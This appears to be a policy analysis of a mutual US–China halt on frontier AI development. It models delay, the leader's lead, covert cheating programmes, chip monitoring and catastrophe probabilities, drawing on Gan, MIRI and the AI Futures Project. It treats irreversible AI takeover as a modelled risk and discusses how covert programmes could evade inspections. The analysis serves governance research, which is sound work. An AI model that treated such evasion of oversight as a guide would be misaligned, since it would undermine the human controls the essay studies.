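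The development times are long compared with the response window. If a halt began before the technical methods were ready, inspectors might have to rely on physical access throughout the first two years, while the response window shrank from 12 months to under six. MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, allows for this delay by giving inspectors continuous access to the chips at first. Tamper-resistant controls would be developed later so that countries could use their chips with fewer inspections.

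By mid-2026, engineers had started to build some of the equipment. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two projects. Amodo, a hardware company, is building a pilot on one rack of Nvidia chips that would repeat some of the chips' computations to check what they had been doing. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo has a commercial interest in the field, but it claims only a single-rack pilot. The field is still small. About 40 people drew up plans for developing the methods at a workshop described in *all hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*.

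One of the simpler technical ideas is to remove the fast connections between racks of chips. Companies need these connections to train large models, but can serve customers with much slower ones. If each rack could send only 10 megabytes a second, it would need about a day to send a full update for a model with a trillion parameters. However, a rough calculation, extrapolated from a much smaller model, suggests that compressed updates could let training continue at about a tenth of its normal speed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says monitoring should aim for a much larger slowdown, making a forbidden training run take more than a hundred times as long.

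If a tenfold slowdown has the same effect as losing nine-tenths of the compute, research would still run at 32% of normal speed, using Gan's elasticity. That is more than four times as fast as Plan A's covert programme. Even a hundredfold slowdown would leave research at 10% of normal speed.

Work done before a halt could make it more likely to succeed. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, argues that research and policy changes now can reduce both the cost of verification and the security risks it creates. In Gan's game, halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement by almost 13 months, more than any other change in the table.

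Some ways of making cheating harder would also slow a complying country's response. If inspectors had removed the fast connections from every data centre, the complying country would have to reinstall its own before it could train a large model. If that took two months, the agreement in Gan's main example would end at month 10.9 instead of 18.9, unless the slower connections delayed the cheat by at least two months.

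## What does a complete estimate look like, and which assumptions change it most?

A full estimate covers how long the halt delays the dangerous capability and how much lead the leader still has at the restart. The estimate here is an illustration built from published inputs, not a forecast. It assumes that the United States is six months ahead of China, and that both countries halt for 24 months and then restart together. The halt begins when the Automated Coder arrives, 18 months before full-speed development would reach TED-AI. AI Futures Project members' median dates for the Automated Coder range from 2027 to 2030, so such a halt could begin soon.

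### The estimate step by step

If both countries stop buying chips, TED-AI arrives 24 months late. If they keep buying at Gan's rate, labs restart with four times the research capacity and finish the remaining 18 months of work in 6.5 months, so TED-AI arrives about 12.5 months late.

Hardware affects the lead mainly after the pause, when both sides start using their chips again. If purchases continue as planned, the ratio of American to Chinese compute rises to 24, as it would have without the pause. If both sides stop buying, the ratio stays at 16, which shortens the American lead by about one month, assuming Chinese labs keep making up half of the lead by distillation.

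The last step is cheating. China runs a covert programme with 0.5% of the compute that frontier research used before the halt. Its own research moves at the square root of that share, or 7.1% of the old frontier speed. If the programme learns nothing more from American models, it closes a six-month lead in

*6 / 0.071 = 85 months*

In 24 months it gains 1.7 months, so the American lead falls from 6 months to 4.3.

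The answer changes completely if the programme keeps learning from the leader's existing models, papers and stolen methods. If diffusion closes 13% of the remaining gap every month, as in the example with a 12-month catch-up time, the catch-up formula gives

*ln(1 + 0.133 × 6 / 0.071) / 0.133 = 19 months*

The covert programme would draw level five months before the halt ended.

This second figure overstates the danger. In Gan's equation, diffusion depends on the size of the gap but not on the follower's compute, which implies that a programme with a single chip would close 96% of the gap in two years. But developers need compute to train on a stronger model's answers and to check that a borrowed method works. The 13% also describes a whole country's AI industry, not one hidden site.

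Nobody has measured how much slower diffusion gets when the learner has less compute. The table shows how much depends on it.

| Covert programme's diffusion rate, compared with normal | Time to close the six-month lead | Lead left after 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85 months | 4.3 months |
| 7% | 62 months | 3.3 months |
| 25% | 40 months | 1.5 months |
| 50% | 28 months | 0.4 months |
| 100% | 19 months | follower 0.4 months ahead |

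At 7%, compute limits diffusion as severely as it limits the programme's own research. That probably understates how much the cheat could absorb, because some knowledge takes little compute to acquire. DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens to distil its R1 model into smaller ones, and 500,000 hidden chips could repeat that distillation many times. Large-scale reinforcement learning takes much more compute, so the full rate is hard to believe too. The middle of the table looks most realistic, but it still ranges from a modest loss to the loss of almost the whole lead.

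The leader can limit the damage by protecting its unreleased models. Suppose these models account for two of its six months of lead and nobody steals them. Diffusion could then take the covert programme only as far as the released models, and the programme would have to cover the rest through its own research. Even at the full diffusion rate, the leader would still be 1.4 months ahead after two years.

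### A tight halt and a leaky halt

The next table puts the pieces together for two versions of the halt. In both, nobody detects the covert programme before the restart.

| | Tight case | Leaky case |
|---|---|---|
| **Inputs** | | |
| Length of the halt | 24 months | 24 months |
| Full-speed work left before TED-AI | 18 months | 18 months |
| American lead at the start | 6 months | 6 months |
| Research elasticity | 0.5 | 0.5 |
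| Chip purchases during the halt | none | compute doubles every six months |
| Growth of compute after the restart | doubles every six months | doubles every six months |
| Ratio of American to Chinese compute at the start | 16 | 16 |
| Ratio at the restart (24 without a halt) | 16 | 24 |
| Covert programme's share of research compute | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Diffusion to the covert programme | none | 13% of the gap a month |
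| **Results** | | |
| Net delay | 24 months | 12.5 months |
| Ground gained by cheating | 1.7 months | 6.4 months |
| American lead at the restart | 4.3 months | none; China 0.4 months ahead |
| Later effect of the compute ratio | about 1 month lost | none |

The tight case delays TED-AI for almost twice as long and preserves most of the lead. Its one disadvantage is that it lowers the ratio of American to Chinese compute, because the Americans give up more planned growth than the Chinese do.

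China's advantage in the leaky case would not last. American labs would restart with 24 times as much compute and, in theory, regain the lead within a week, although a real training run would take longer. The greater risk is in the last five months of the halt, when China is secretly ahead and the United States thinks it has a comfortable lead. This would do harm only if China could use a small advantage before the restart.

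Governments could also mix the two cases. If a treaty stopped chip purchases but did nothing about stolen or published methods, TED-AI would be delayed by 24 months and the United States could still lose its whole lead. If chip purchases continued but ideas stayed secure, the delay would be 12.5 months and the lead would be 4.3 months.

Detecting the covert programme would change both answers. If inspectors find it in month 12 and the United States restarts at once, the halt lasts only a year, and the net delay is 12 months if nobody bought chips and 5.2 months if everyone did. A small covert programme can therefore greatly reduce the delay even if it never threatens the lead.

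### Why the months do not simply add up

Research speeds up as compute grows and models improve, but the calculation above subtracts months of cheating from months of lead as if all months were alike.

The leader's compute doubled in the six months before the halt, so it made its early progress in that period with fewer chips than it had at the end. At the speed it had reached when the halt began, the same six months of progress would take only 5.1 months. The covert programme runs at 7.1% of that final speed, so it would close the lead in 72 months rather than 85. After two years, the leader would be 3.7 months ahead instead of 4.3.

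A larger correction comes at the restart, because a gap that took the leader six months to cover before the halt may take only a few weeks after it. With four times the research capacity, the leader could cover that gap in 1.2 months. If purchases stop, the same ground still takes 4.4 months.

A safer method is to calculate the remaining capability gap first and convert it to months only at the end, using the speed each side will have at that point. The simple sum is precise enough to show that diffusion matters more than the compute ratio, but not to distinguish a lead of 3.7 months from one of 4.3.

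### What small changes do

Gan's catch-up formula gives the most useful published rules for the lead. A small percentage cut in the follower's own research lengthens the catch-up time by that percentage of the lead. The same cut in diffusion lengthens it by that percentage of the difference between the catch-up time and the lead. If the lead is six months and the catch-up time is 12, the difference is also six months, so a 10% cut in either research or diffusion adds about 0.6 months.

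The shorter the lead is compared with the catch-up time, the more the follower must depend on diffusion, and so the more a government gains by reducing diffusion.

| Lead | Catch-up time | Gain from a 10% cut in the follower's research | Gain from a 10% cut in diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 12 months | 0.4 months | 0.8 months |
| 6 months | 12 months | 0.6 months | 0.6 months |
| 8 months | 12 months | 0.8 months | 0.4 months |

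At an elasticity of 0.5, a government would have to remove 19% of the follower's research compute to slow its research by 10%. Slowing the growth of the follower's compute does less at first, since the chips it already has keep working. When Gan halves the growth of the follower's research capacity, the catch-up time rises from 12 months to 13.3.

In the leaky case, cutting the covert programme's research by 10% adds 0.7 months to the 19 months, and cutting diffusion by 10% adds 1.3. Protecting secrets adds more time than finding more of the programme's chips because its own research is so weak. In the tight case, diffusion is already zero, so only finding chips helps.

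### Faster compute growth and a longer takeoff

Faster compute growth shortens the delay if companies keep buying chips. If compute doubled every three months instead of every six, a 24-month halt would delay TED-AI by 9.1 months rather than 12.5.

Growth may instead be slower than Gan assumes. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's stock of compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year, compared with fourfold in the example. At 2.2-fold, the net delay is 15.5 months. Epoch AI also expected each further tenfold increase in scale to add about a year to the time between starting a project and using it. If so, a later halt would produce a smaller overhang. But if the halt stopped purchases, its effects would last longer after it ended, because companies would wait longer for new data centres.

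The length of the takeoff period, from the Automated Coder to TED-AI, affects the delay even more. Gan reports that the AI Futures Model's median forecasts for this period range from 9 to 18 months, while its 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years. The table applies the net-delay formula to a 24-month halt with continued purchases.

| Takeoff period at full speed | Net delay |
|---|---|
| 9 months | 17.7 months |
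| 18 months | 12.5 months |
| 36 months | 5.5 months |
| 43 months (about 3.6 years) | 3.8 months |

Missing two years at the start of a long takeoff sets companies back only slightly, as with any distant capability. Stopping purchases avoids this problem because the delay is 24 months in every row.

The same uncertainty hardly affects the lead. When Gan doubles the takeoff period to 36 months and refits the model, the follower's catch-up time after two years of compliance is 5.80 months instead of 5.74.

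### A follower with equal compute

If the weak follower in Gan's main example had as much compute as the leader, its catch-up time would fall from 12 months to 4.4, even with no diffusion.

A follower that relies only on its own research needs

*catch-up time = ln[1 + (1 − e^(−g × L)) / r] / g*

Here *L* is the lead in months, *g* is the monthly growth of research capacity (0.058), and *r* is the follower's research capacity divided by the leader's. With *L* = 6 and *r* = 1, the term inside the brackets is 1.293 and the follower needs 4.4 months to close the gap. This is less than the lead because the follower does the same research with more chips than the leader had at the time. If the follower keeps buying chips for two years and then breaks the halt, it needs only 1.2 months.

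In this formula, a lead in compute can make up for a smaller lead in capability. Using the example's costs, Gan calculates that a monitored halt is worth starting only if a follower with the leader's compute is at least 11.6 months behind. That threshold falls to 7.3 months if the follower has half the leader's compute, and to 4.9 months if it has a quarter. The United States could therefore accept a smaller lead in models as long as it kept a large lead in chips.

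Deterring a follower with equal compute takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as deterring the weak follower. No agreement with the equal-compute follower is possible at Gan's normal monitoring cost, though an agreement could at least begin if monitoring cost half as much.

China has far less compute than the US today, but on Forethought's figures Plan A would bring it much closer to parity by 2040. The agreement's own hardware terms could therefore make it much harder to enforce over time, even if it looks safe given China's compute in 2026.

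### Which inputs matter most

Which assumptions matter most depends on whether a government cares more about delay or about the lead. The table changes one input at a time, starting from a 24-month halt with continued compute purchases and no diffusion to the covert programme. That starting case gives a net delay of 12.5 months and leaves a lead of 4.3 months.

| Input | Range | Net delay (months) | Lead at the restart (months) | How well people know it |
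|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the takeoff period | 9 to 36 months | 17.7 to 5.5 | unchanged | poorly |
| Chip purchases | stop or continue | 24 or 12.5 | unchanged; about 1 lost later if they stop | a treaty can settle it |
| Compute growth | 2.2-fold to 16-fold a year | 15.5 to 9.1 | unchanged | fairly well for recent years |
| Research elasticity | 0.3 to 0.9 | 15.2 to 9.6 | 1.1 to 5.8 | poorly |
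| Diffusion to the covert programme | none to normal | unchanged | 4.3 to −0.4 | not measured |
| Lead at the start | 4 to 8 months | unchanged | 2.3 to 6.3 | best of all |
| Covert share of research compute | 0.2% to 2.8% | unchanged | 4.9 to 2.0 | within a factor of about 14 |

The range for hidden compute comes from Plan A's estimate of what China could secretly set aside, assuming half of the world's AI compute goes to research. The upper end of the elasticity range comes from a forum participant who expects that ten times the compute would make fully automated AI research about eight times as fast.

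Chip purchases and the length of the takeoff period affect the delay about equally. Governments can ban chip purchases in the treaty and check compliance at a small number of factories, and then the length of the takeoff period no longer matters much. A government that wants a predictable delay should therefore start with chip purchases.

The estimate of the lead depends most on diffusion and elasticity, which are both poorly understood. The uncertainty in the starting lead, a few months either way, is no larger than theirs, although the starting lead gets most of the public attention. Researchers have also studied the starting lead far more, so an experiment on how compute limits copying would improve the estimate more than better model comparisons would. Labs could run one without a treaty by giving the same published methods to teams with different numbers of chips and measuring how quickly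 each team closes a known gap.

Elasticity is the only input in the table that changes both the delay and the covert programme's gain. For a government that wants a long delay and a large lead, any change in elasticity helps with one and hurts the other. At 0.9, the restart recovers more of the lost time, but the covert programme gains only 0.2 months in two years. At 0.3, the delay is longer, but the covert programme gains 4.9 months.

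Other published sensitivity analyses measure different outcomes. Gan varies five inputs, including the diffusion rate, to see how long a monitored agreement could last, and finds that compute growth and the cost of monitoring matter most. Gan doesn't test whether diffusion depends on the follower's compute. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* simulates military strikes on AI compute, varying the scale and type of attack. It finds that losing chip production matters far more than losing data centres, which fits the importance of purchases in this estimate.

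*Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* considers five uncertain factors, including the speed of takeoff and the time China needs to catch up. Four settings for each give 4^5, or 1,024, possible worlds. The essay has Claude choose probabilities for these worlds and doesn't present the result as accurate. It argues that whether safety rules make America lose the race depends on which world you are in, so a single average can hide cases where the answer reverses. The tight and leaky cases differ for the same reason.

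### Objections to the form of the model

All of these sensitivity analyses use the same equation, in which compute determines the speed of research, so they don't show how the estimate would change if that equation is wrong.

It could fail if someone invents a different kind of AI that needs far less compute. One reader of Plan A points out that a human brain may do about a million billion operations a second, roughly as many as one H100 chip. If somebody learned to use chips as efficiently as a brain uses its neurons, a covert programme with 500,000 chips could run half a million human-level researchers, and the 85-month figure would no longer apply.

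*Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* includes the reply that sudden architectural improvements that work with far less than frontier compute have been rare, though they would be more of a worry if a treaty greatly increased the effort going into finding them. This is reasonable for a short halt, but the risk grows with the halt's length. If the chance of such a discovery were 2% a year, to pick a number for illustration, the risk would be 4% over two years and 33% over 20. A halt might also raise the yearly chance above its historical level, because researchers could usually get more chips in the past, and those who can't have a stronger reason to look for methods that need fewer.

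Another reader of Plan A thinks data could replace compute as the main bottleneck between 2028 and 2030, and cites the rapid growth of companies such as Mercor that sell expert-made training data. If that happens, extra chips would speed up the restart less, and the net delay would be closer to the full 24 months. But labs could use the halt to collect data. To limit this, the AI Futures Project would bar companies from training on customer data or buying AI-generated data from outside.

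The effect on cheating is harder to predict. If progress depends less on compute, a covert programme loses less by having few chips, just as it does when the elasticity is low. But it might struggle to secretly hire thousands of experts to write training tasks. Buying or stealing finished datasets would be easier, so diffusion would matter even more than in the leaky case.

The estimate also assumes that both countries stop for exactly 24 months and return to full speed on the same day. International agreements often end in a less orderly way. As Astral Codex Ten notes, treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but the last of them broke down in 2023 over Ukraine and expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Forethought expects political support for an AI halt to be fragile too, because presidents change and the public may lose interest.

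An early collapse would shorten the delay considerably. If the treaty has an even chance of failing after one year, the average net delay falls from 12.5 months to 8.9 with continued chip purchases, and from 24 months to 18 with none. Planned chip purchases may also change. Gan lists as a limitation the assumption that compute grows on schedule regardless of the treaty. Governments that expect a collapse might buy extra chips, which would speed up the later race.

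After the restart, politics could still slow the labs. Auditors and approval procedures might stay, and researchers who left might not return. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* argues that such costs are larger than they look, and that Facebook's legal department, with about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, slows the business by much more than 2.5%. The essay doesn't measure that slowdown. If the argument is right, both countries would need more than 6.5 months to finish the work after the restart, and the net delay would be longer. If only American labs kept the extra rules, the United States would also lose some of its lead.

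The last objection is that months are a poor unit for measuring a lead, because progress accelerates during a takeoff. In Gan's model, the first month of a full-speed takeoff covers 1.3% of the distance from the Automated Coder to TED-AI, and the last month covers about 25%. A six-month lead is 6% of that distance at the start of the takeoff and 71% at the end. A treaty that preserved a six-month lead could therefore leave the follower almost equal or far behind, depending on when the treaty began.

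A reader of the *Contra Scott* essay argues the opposite, that the capability gap exaggerates the leader's advantage and that lead time in months is a better measure. Even a leader whose AI is a million times better may be only a few months ahead, the reader says, and a rival that improves faster could still win. Which measure is better depends on whether the leader can do something decisive in those months, such as buying up the world's chips.

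Counting months of delay also leaves out how fast AI advances after the halt. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* measures the maximum speed of takeoff instead. It finds that pausing work on software efficiency can raise that speed, much as extra investment does, because labs begin the takeoff with enough compute to run more AI researchers. In the example here, if compute purchases continue, the halt delays TED-AI by 12.5 months but shortens the takeoff from 18 months to 6.5. Governments would then have about a third as much time to react to each new model.

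## What do the months buy, and who thinks them worth the price?

To decide whether to halt AI development, a government needs to know how many months the halt would set it back, how far the halt would reduce the chance of catastrophe, and how bad it would be to lose the lead.

A simple calculation shows how the two trade off. Suppose a country that races is certain to keep its lead, and one that halts is certain to lose it. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe in a race and *q* the chance after a halt, and count a catastrophe as worth nothing. The halt is worthwhile if losing the lead would destroy less than this share of the future's value:

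*1 − (1 − p) / (1 − q)*

| Chance of catastrophe in a race | Chance after a halt | Largest loss worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 75% | 40% | 58% |

The first two rows are invented, and the third uses an example from the AI Futures Project. People who agree on the estimated number of months can therefore still disagree about the halt. The calculation also overstates the case against halts, because a freeze in place should erase much less than the leader's whole lead.

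### What a lead is worth

When President Trump signed the accord with AI companies in September, he predicted "a winner and a loser" and probably no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. If second place is worth nothing, no reduction in risk can justify a halt that loses the lead.

Trump also thinks the danger is small. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* quotes him calling the warnings "a hoax" and saying robots won't take over the world. Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) reports that he has argued winning would help address the risks. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, says companies frightened by their own unreleased models can slow down without anyone's permission. Sacks suspects them of wanting rules that would hold back newer rivals.

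Others value the lead partly because it gives the leader time to be careful. The 2024 essay *The Free World Must Prevail*, from Situational Awareness, predicts that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. It also argues that every month of lead matters for safety, because two countries in a tight race would both abandon caution.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) similarly argues that if Chinese labs were close behind, American companies would feel pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate them. Anthropic also fears that AI could let an authoritarian government watch and repress its citizens without human enforcers. But it thinks the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and expects a continuing contest. On that view, a lost month does some harm but doesn't settle the outcome.

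Amodei wants to slow down without letting China overtake the United States. AP reports his argument that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little strategic advantage. He compares this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country able to deter the other. He thinks any agreement with China needs either strong verification or terms so limited that a breach wouldn't bring an overwhelming military advantage. According to Kumari, he would also use chip controls and better security to widen the US lead over the next three to five years, which would give the United States more months in which to slow down.

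Amodei rejects a full halt because he thinks companies can build AI safely and doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first. He adds that Anthropic would stop developing AI if it no longer believed it could do so safely.

Fist, Khan and colleagues at IFP are less sure that the benefits of even pacing outweigh its downsides, especially if governments regulate badly. Their *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* does recommend extending the American lead to gain time for managing risks and more leverage in negotiations. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* warns that restraint can make the world less safe by concentrating power or unwisely giving ground to authoritarian regimes.

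Scher and colleagues at MIRI would accept losing the lead. They say that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable, and that governments already take strict precautions against far less likely and far smaller disasters. By the formula above, removing a 10% risk justifies losing the lead only if the loss reduces the future's value by less than a tenth. But they believe the danger is much greater than 10% on the current path. They also see less to gain from winning, because one to ten people might control a superintelligence, with little public oversight. And under their agreement, China could not use the lost American lead to build superintelligence first.

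Some critics doubt that a few months matter so much. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks which capabilities the lead is supposed to be in, and how a small advantage in models would become military domination when industry, energy and alliances also count. He also asks why we should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to make those irrelevant. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* says neither country is likely to hold a lead large enough to impose its values for long. If so, the leader would lose less from a halt than Trump fears, but the large, lasting lead that Anthropic wants may also be out of reach.

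### How much risk the months remove

In one example from the AI Futures Project, a full-speed takeoff carries a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. If independent assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps that risk, the chance falls to about 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. The group offers these numbers "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about how fast takeoff will be and how hard it is to make AI safe.

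Even the lower figure would allow each of three companies a risk of roughly 1% a month. The group admits this is enormous. By comparison, American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

Gan's model uses the same numbers. It has two sources of danger. One is using a model of a given capability, which adds danger every month. The other is training a stronger model, which adds danger with each step in capability. Safety research reduces both:

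*monthly danger = (danger of use + danger per step × speed of progress) × e^(−safety knowledge)*

The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−total danger), so a 75% chance means a total danger of 1.39. Gan assumes that a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts all later danger to 36% of what it would have been. That reduces the 1.39 to 0.49, and using existing models during the year adds about 0.02. The new total of 0.51 means a 40% chance of catastrophe.

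Gan chose a value for the productivity of safety research that would produce that 40%, so the model doesn't independently support the AI Futures Project's example. If safety research were half as productive, the same equation would give 57%.

The next table adds a Chinese programme whose safety research is half as productive as that of the American programme. The two results columns differ in what happens when the first country reaches TED-AI.

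| Scenario | Catastrophe risk if the first arrival ends the danger | Catastrophe risk if both programmes run to completion |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader halts for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Leader halts for 12 months and gives all compute to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Both halt for 12 months | 27% | – |
| Both halt for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

In the first column, China's participation in a one-year halt lowers the risk by only two percentage points. The treaty's main benefit is that it allows a longer halt. A leader acting alone can't wait more than 12 months without being overtaken, but two countries that both comply can wait 24 months and reduce the risk to 7%.

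The risk depends far more on what labs do during the halt than on whether China joins in the first year. It is 29% after a year in which the leader moves its capability research compute to safety research, compared with 71% if all its compute serves customers. A rule that lets labs use compute only to serve customers may be the easiest halt to enforce, but in this model it loses most of the benefit. The AI Futures Project treats such a rule as a stopgap and would also allow safety research if regulators could reliably tell it apart from capability research.

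### Does the first arrival end the danger?

The low figures in the first column depend on the assumption that the first country to reach TED-AI ends the danger from both programmes, for example by using its AI to defend against the other country's. Gan doesn't derive this assumption from the model. In the second column, the follower continues until it reaches TED-AI too, and its less careful programme can still cause a catastrophe.

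With a 24-month mutual halt, the risk of catastrophe is either 7% or 79%, depending on this assumption. The halt still helps in the second case, where a race would carry a 99% risk.

The same assumption affects the value of the lead. If the first arrival ends the danger, the world is safer when the more careful country gets there first, but otherwise the follower's safety practices matter more than who is ahead. After a one-year halt by the leader alone, the risk in the second column is 94%. It falls to 62% if the follower's safety research is as productive as the leader's normally is, and to 47% if the follower adopts half the leader's safety progress. A leader that believed the second column would therefore have good reason to give its safety research away.

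### When a rival turns caution into danger

Some limits that make a country's own companies safer can raise the risk for the world. In Gan's model, the leader's risk with no rival is 75%. The monthly cap on risk lowers it to 65%, and the rule that allows only older models in AI research lowers it to 68%. But if the follower keeps racing, both limits raise the risk for the world because they slow the leader late in the takeoff.

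The extra danger comes from the follower, which has time to reach a similar level with much less safety knowledge. If the first arrival ends the danger, the follower's programme accounts for 13 of the 80 percentage points of global risk in a full-speed race, 47 of 97 under the cap, and 36 of 87 under the rule on older models. Both policies would appear to have worked to a regulator that looked only at American companies.

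Limits on research compute do better in this model because they spread the delay over the whole takeoff. If the leader uses 5% of its compute for capability research and 25% for safety research, the global risk falls to 41%.

Gan's model also shows how much safety a country gives up to stay ahead. If the country has no foreign rival and devotes the normal 5% of compute to safety research, the best constant share for capability research is 0.06%, and the chance of catastrophe is 6%. A leader moving that slowly would lose first place to a racing follower after 13.6 months. The best share that keeps the lead is 2.5%, which leaves a global risk of 57%.

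### When to spend the lead

If a country can delay AI development by only about a year, it has to decide when to use that time. The AI Futures Project would save most of it for late in the takeoff. A fixed limit on research compute uses most of it earlier, while models are less capable.

Gan's model also places most of the danger late, with three-quarters of it in the second half of the capability scale, which labs at full speed cross in the last three months. Yet a single halt by the leader works best if it begins right at the Automated Coder stage, because safety knowledge gained early protects every later stage. If the takeoff takes 36 months instead of 18, the best time to begin is month 14.8, and the halt leaves a risk of 49% rather than 29%.

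The early date depends on Gan's assumption that a month of safety research is equally productive however capable AI models are. The AI Futures Project argues for waiting because better models make that research more productive. Settling the timing requires knowing how much more useful those models would be and whether people could trust their work.

Waiting also has political risks. A government might change its mind, or might not agree that the Automated Coder has arrived until companies have passed more dangerous milestones. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should begin roughly when the Automated Coder arrives, but its members disagree about whether to begin it now. They all support moderate limits now, so that governments and companies learn how to apply them.

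Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

MIRI's researchers think postponing the pause is a mistake because nobody can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear. Once a company has trained a dangerous model, governments must control its use as well as further training, which requires more intrusive inspections. The researchers also doubt that early human-level AI would be trustworthy or capable enough to solve the safety problem quickly. They think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They would therefore prepare for a halt lasting decades, since governments can end it early if the problem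 turns out to be easier.

### What theft does to the value of a lead

A lead is worth less if the follower can steal the leader's technology. The AI Futures Project warns that if American companies raced to superhuman AI with their current security, China might have the same capabilities almost immediately afterwards.

As an invented example, suppose the United States is six months ahead and there is a 60% chance that China steals the best American model and closes the gap. The expected lead is then only 2.4 months. A halt that shortens the six-month lead by two months would reduce the expected lead by only 0.8 months, if the chance of theft stays the same.

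A halt could also give companies time to improve their security. If a short pause shortened the United States' six-month lead by two months but reduced the chance of theft from 60% to 20%, the expected lead would rise from 2.4 months to 3.2. The same pause would increase the expected lead as long as it brought the chance of theft below 40%. The AI Futures Project makes this argument without numbers, suggesting that slower progress and a rapid effort on security could leave the United States further ahead once AI is superhuman.

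This works only if companies use the time to improve security. A treaty could also create new leaks by exposing sensitive information to inspectors, which MIRI's researchers list as a drawback of their own agreement.

Better security would help in other ways too. In Gan's model, halving diffusion lowers the risk after a 12-month halt by the leader from 29% to 25%. It also lets the leader wait 15.2 months without being overtaken, and waiting that long lowers the risk to 18%. Each extra month therefore lowers the risk by about two percentage points, if the first arrival ends the danger.

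Weak security also complicates the plan to save the delay for late in the takeoff, because spies would have longer to steal the leader's most capable models. The AI Futures Project accepts that if companies can't prevent theft, it may be better to spend more of the delay at lower capability levels, where there is less to steal.
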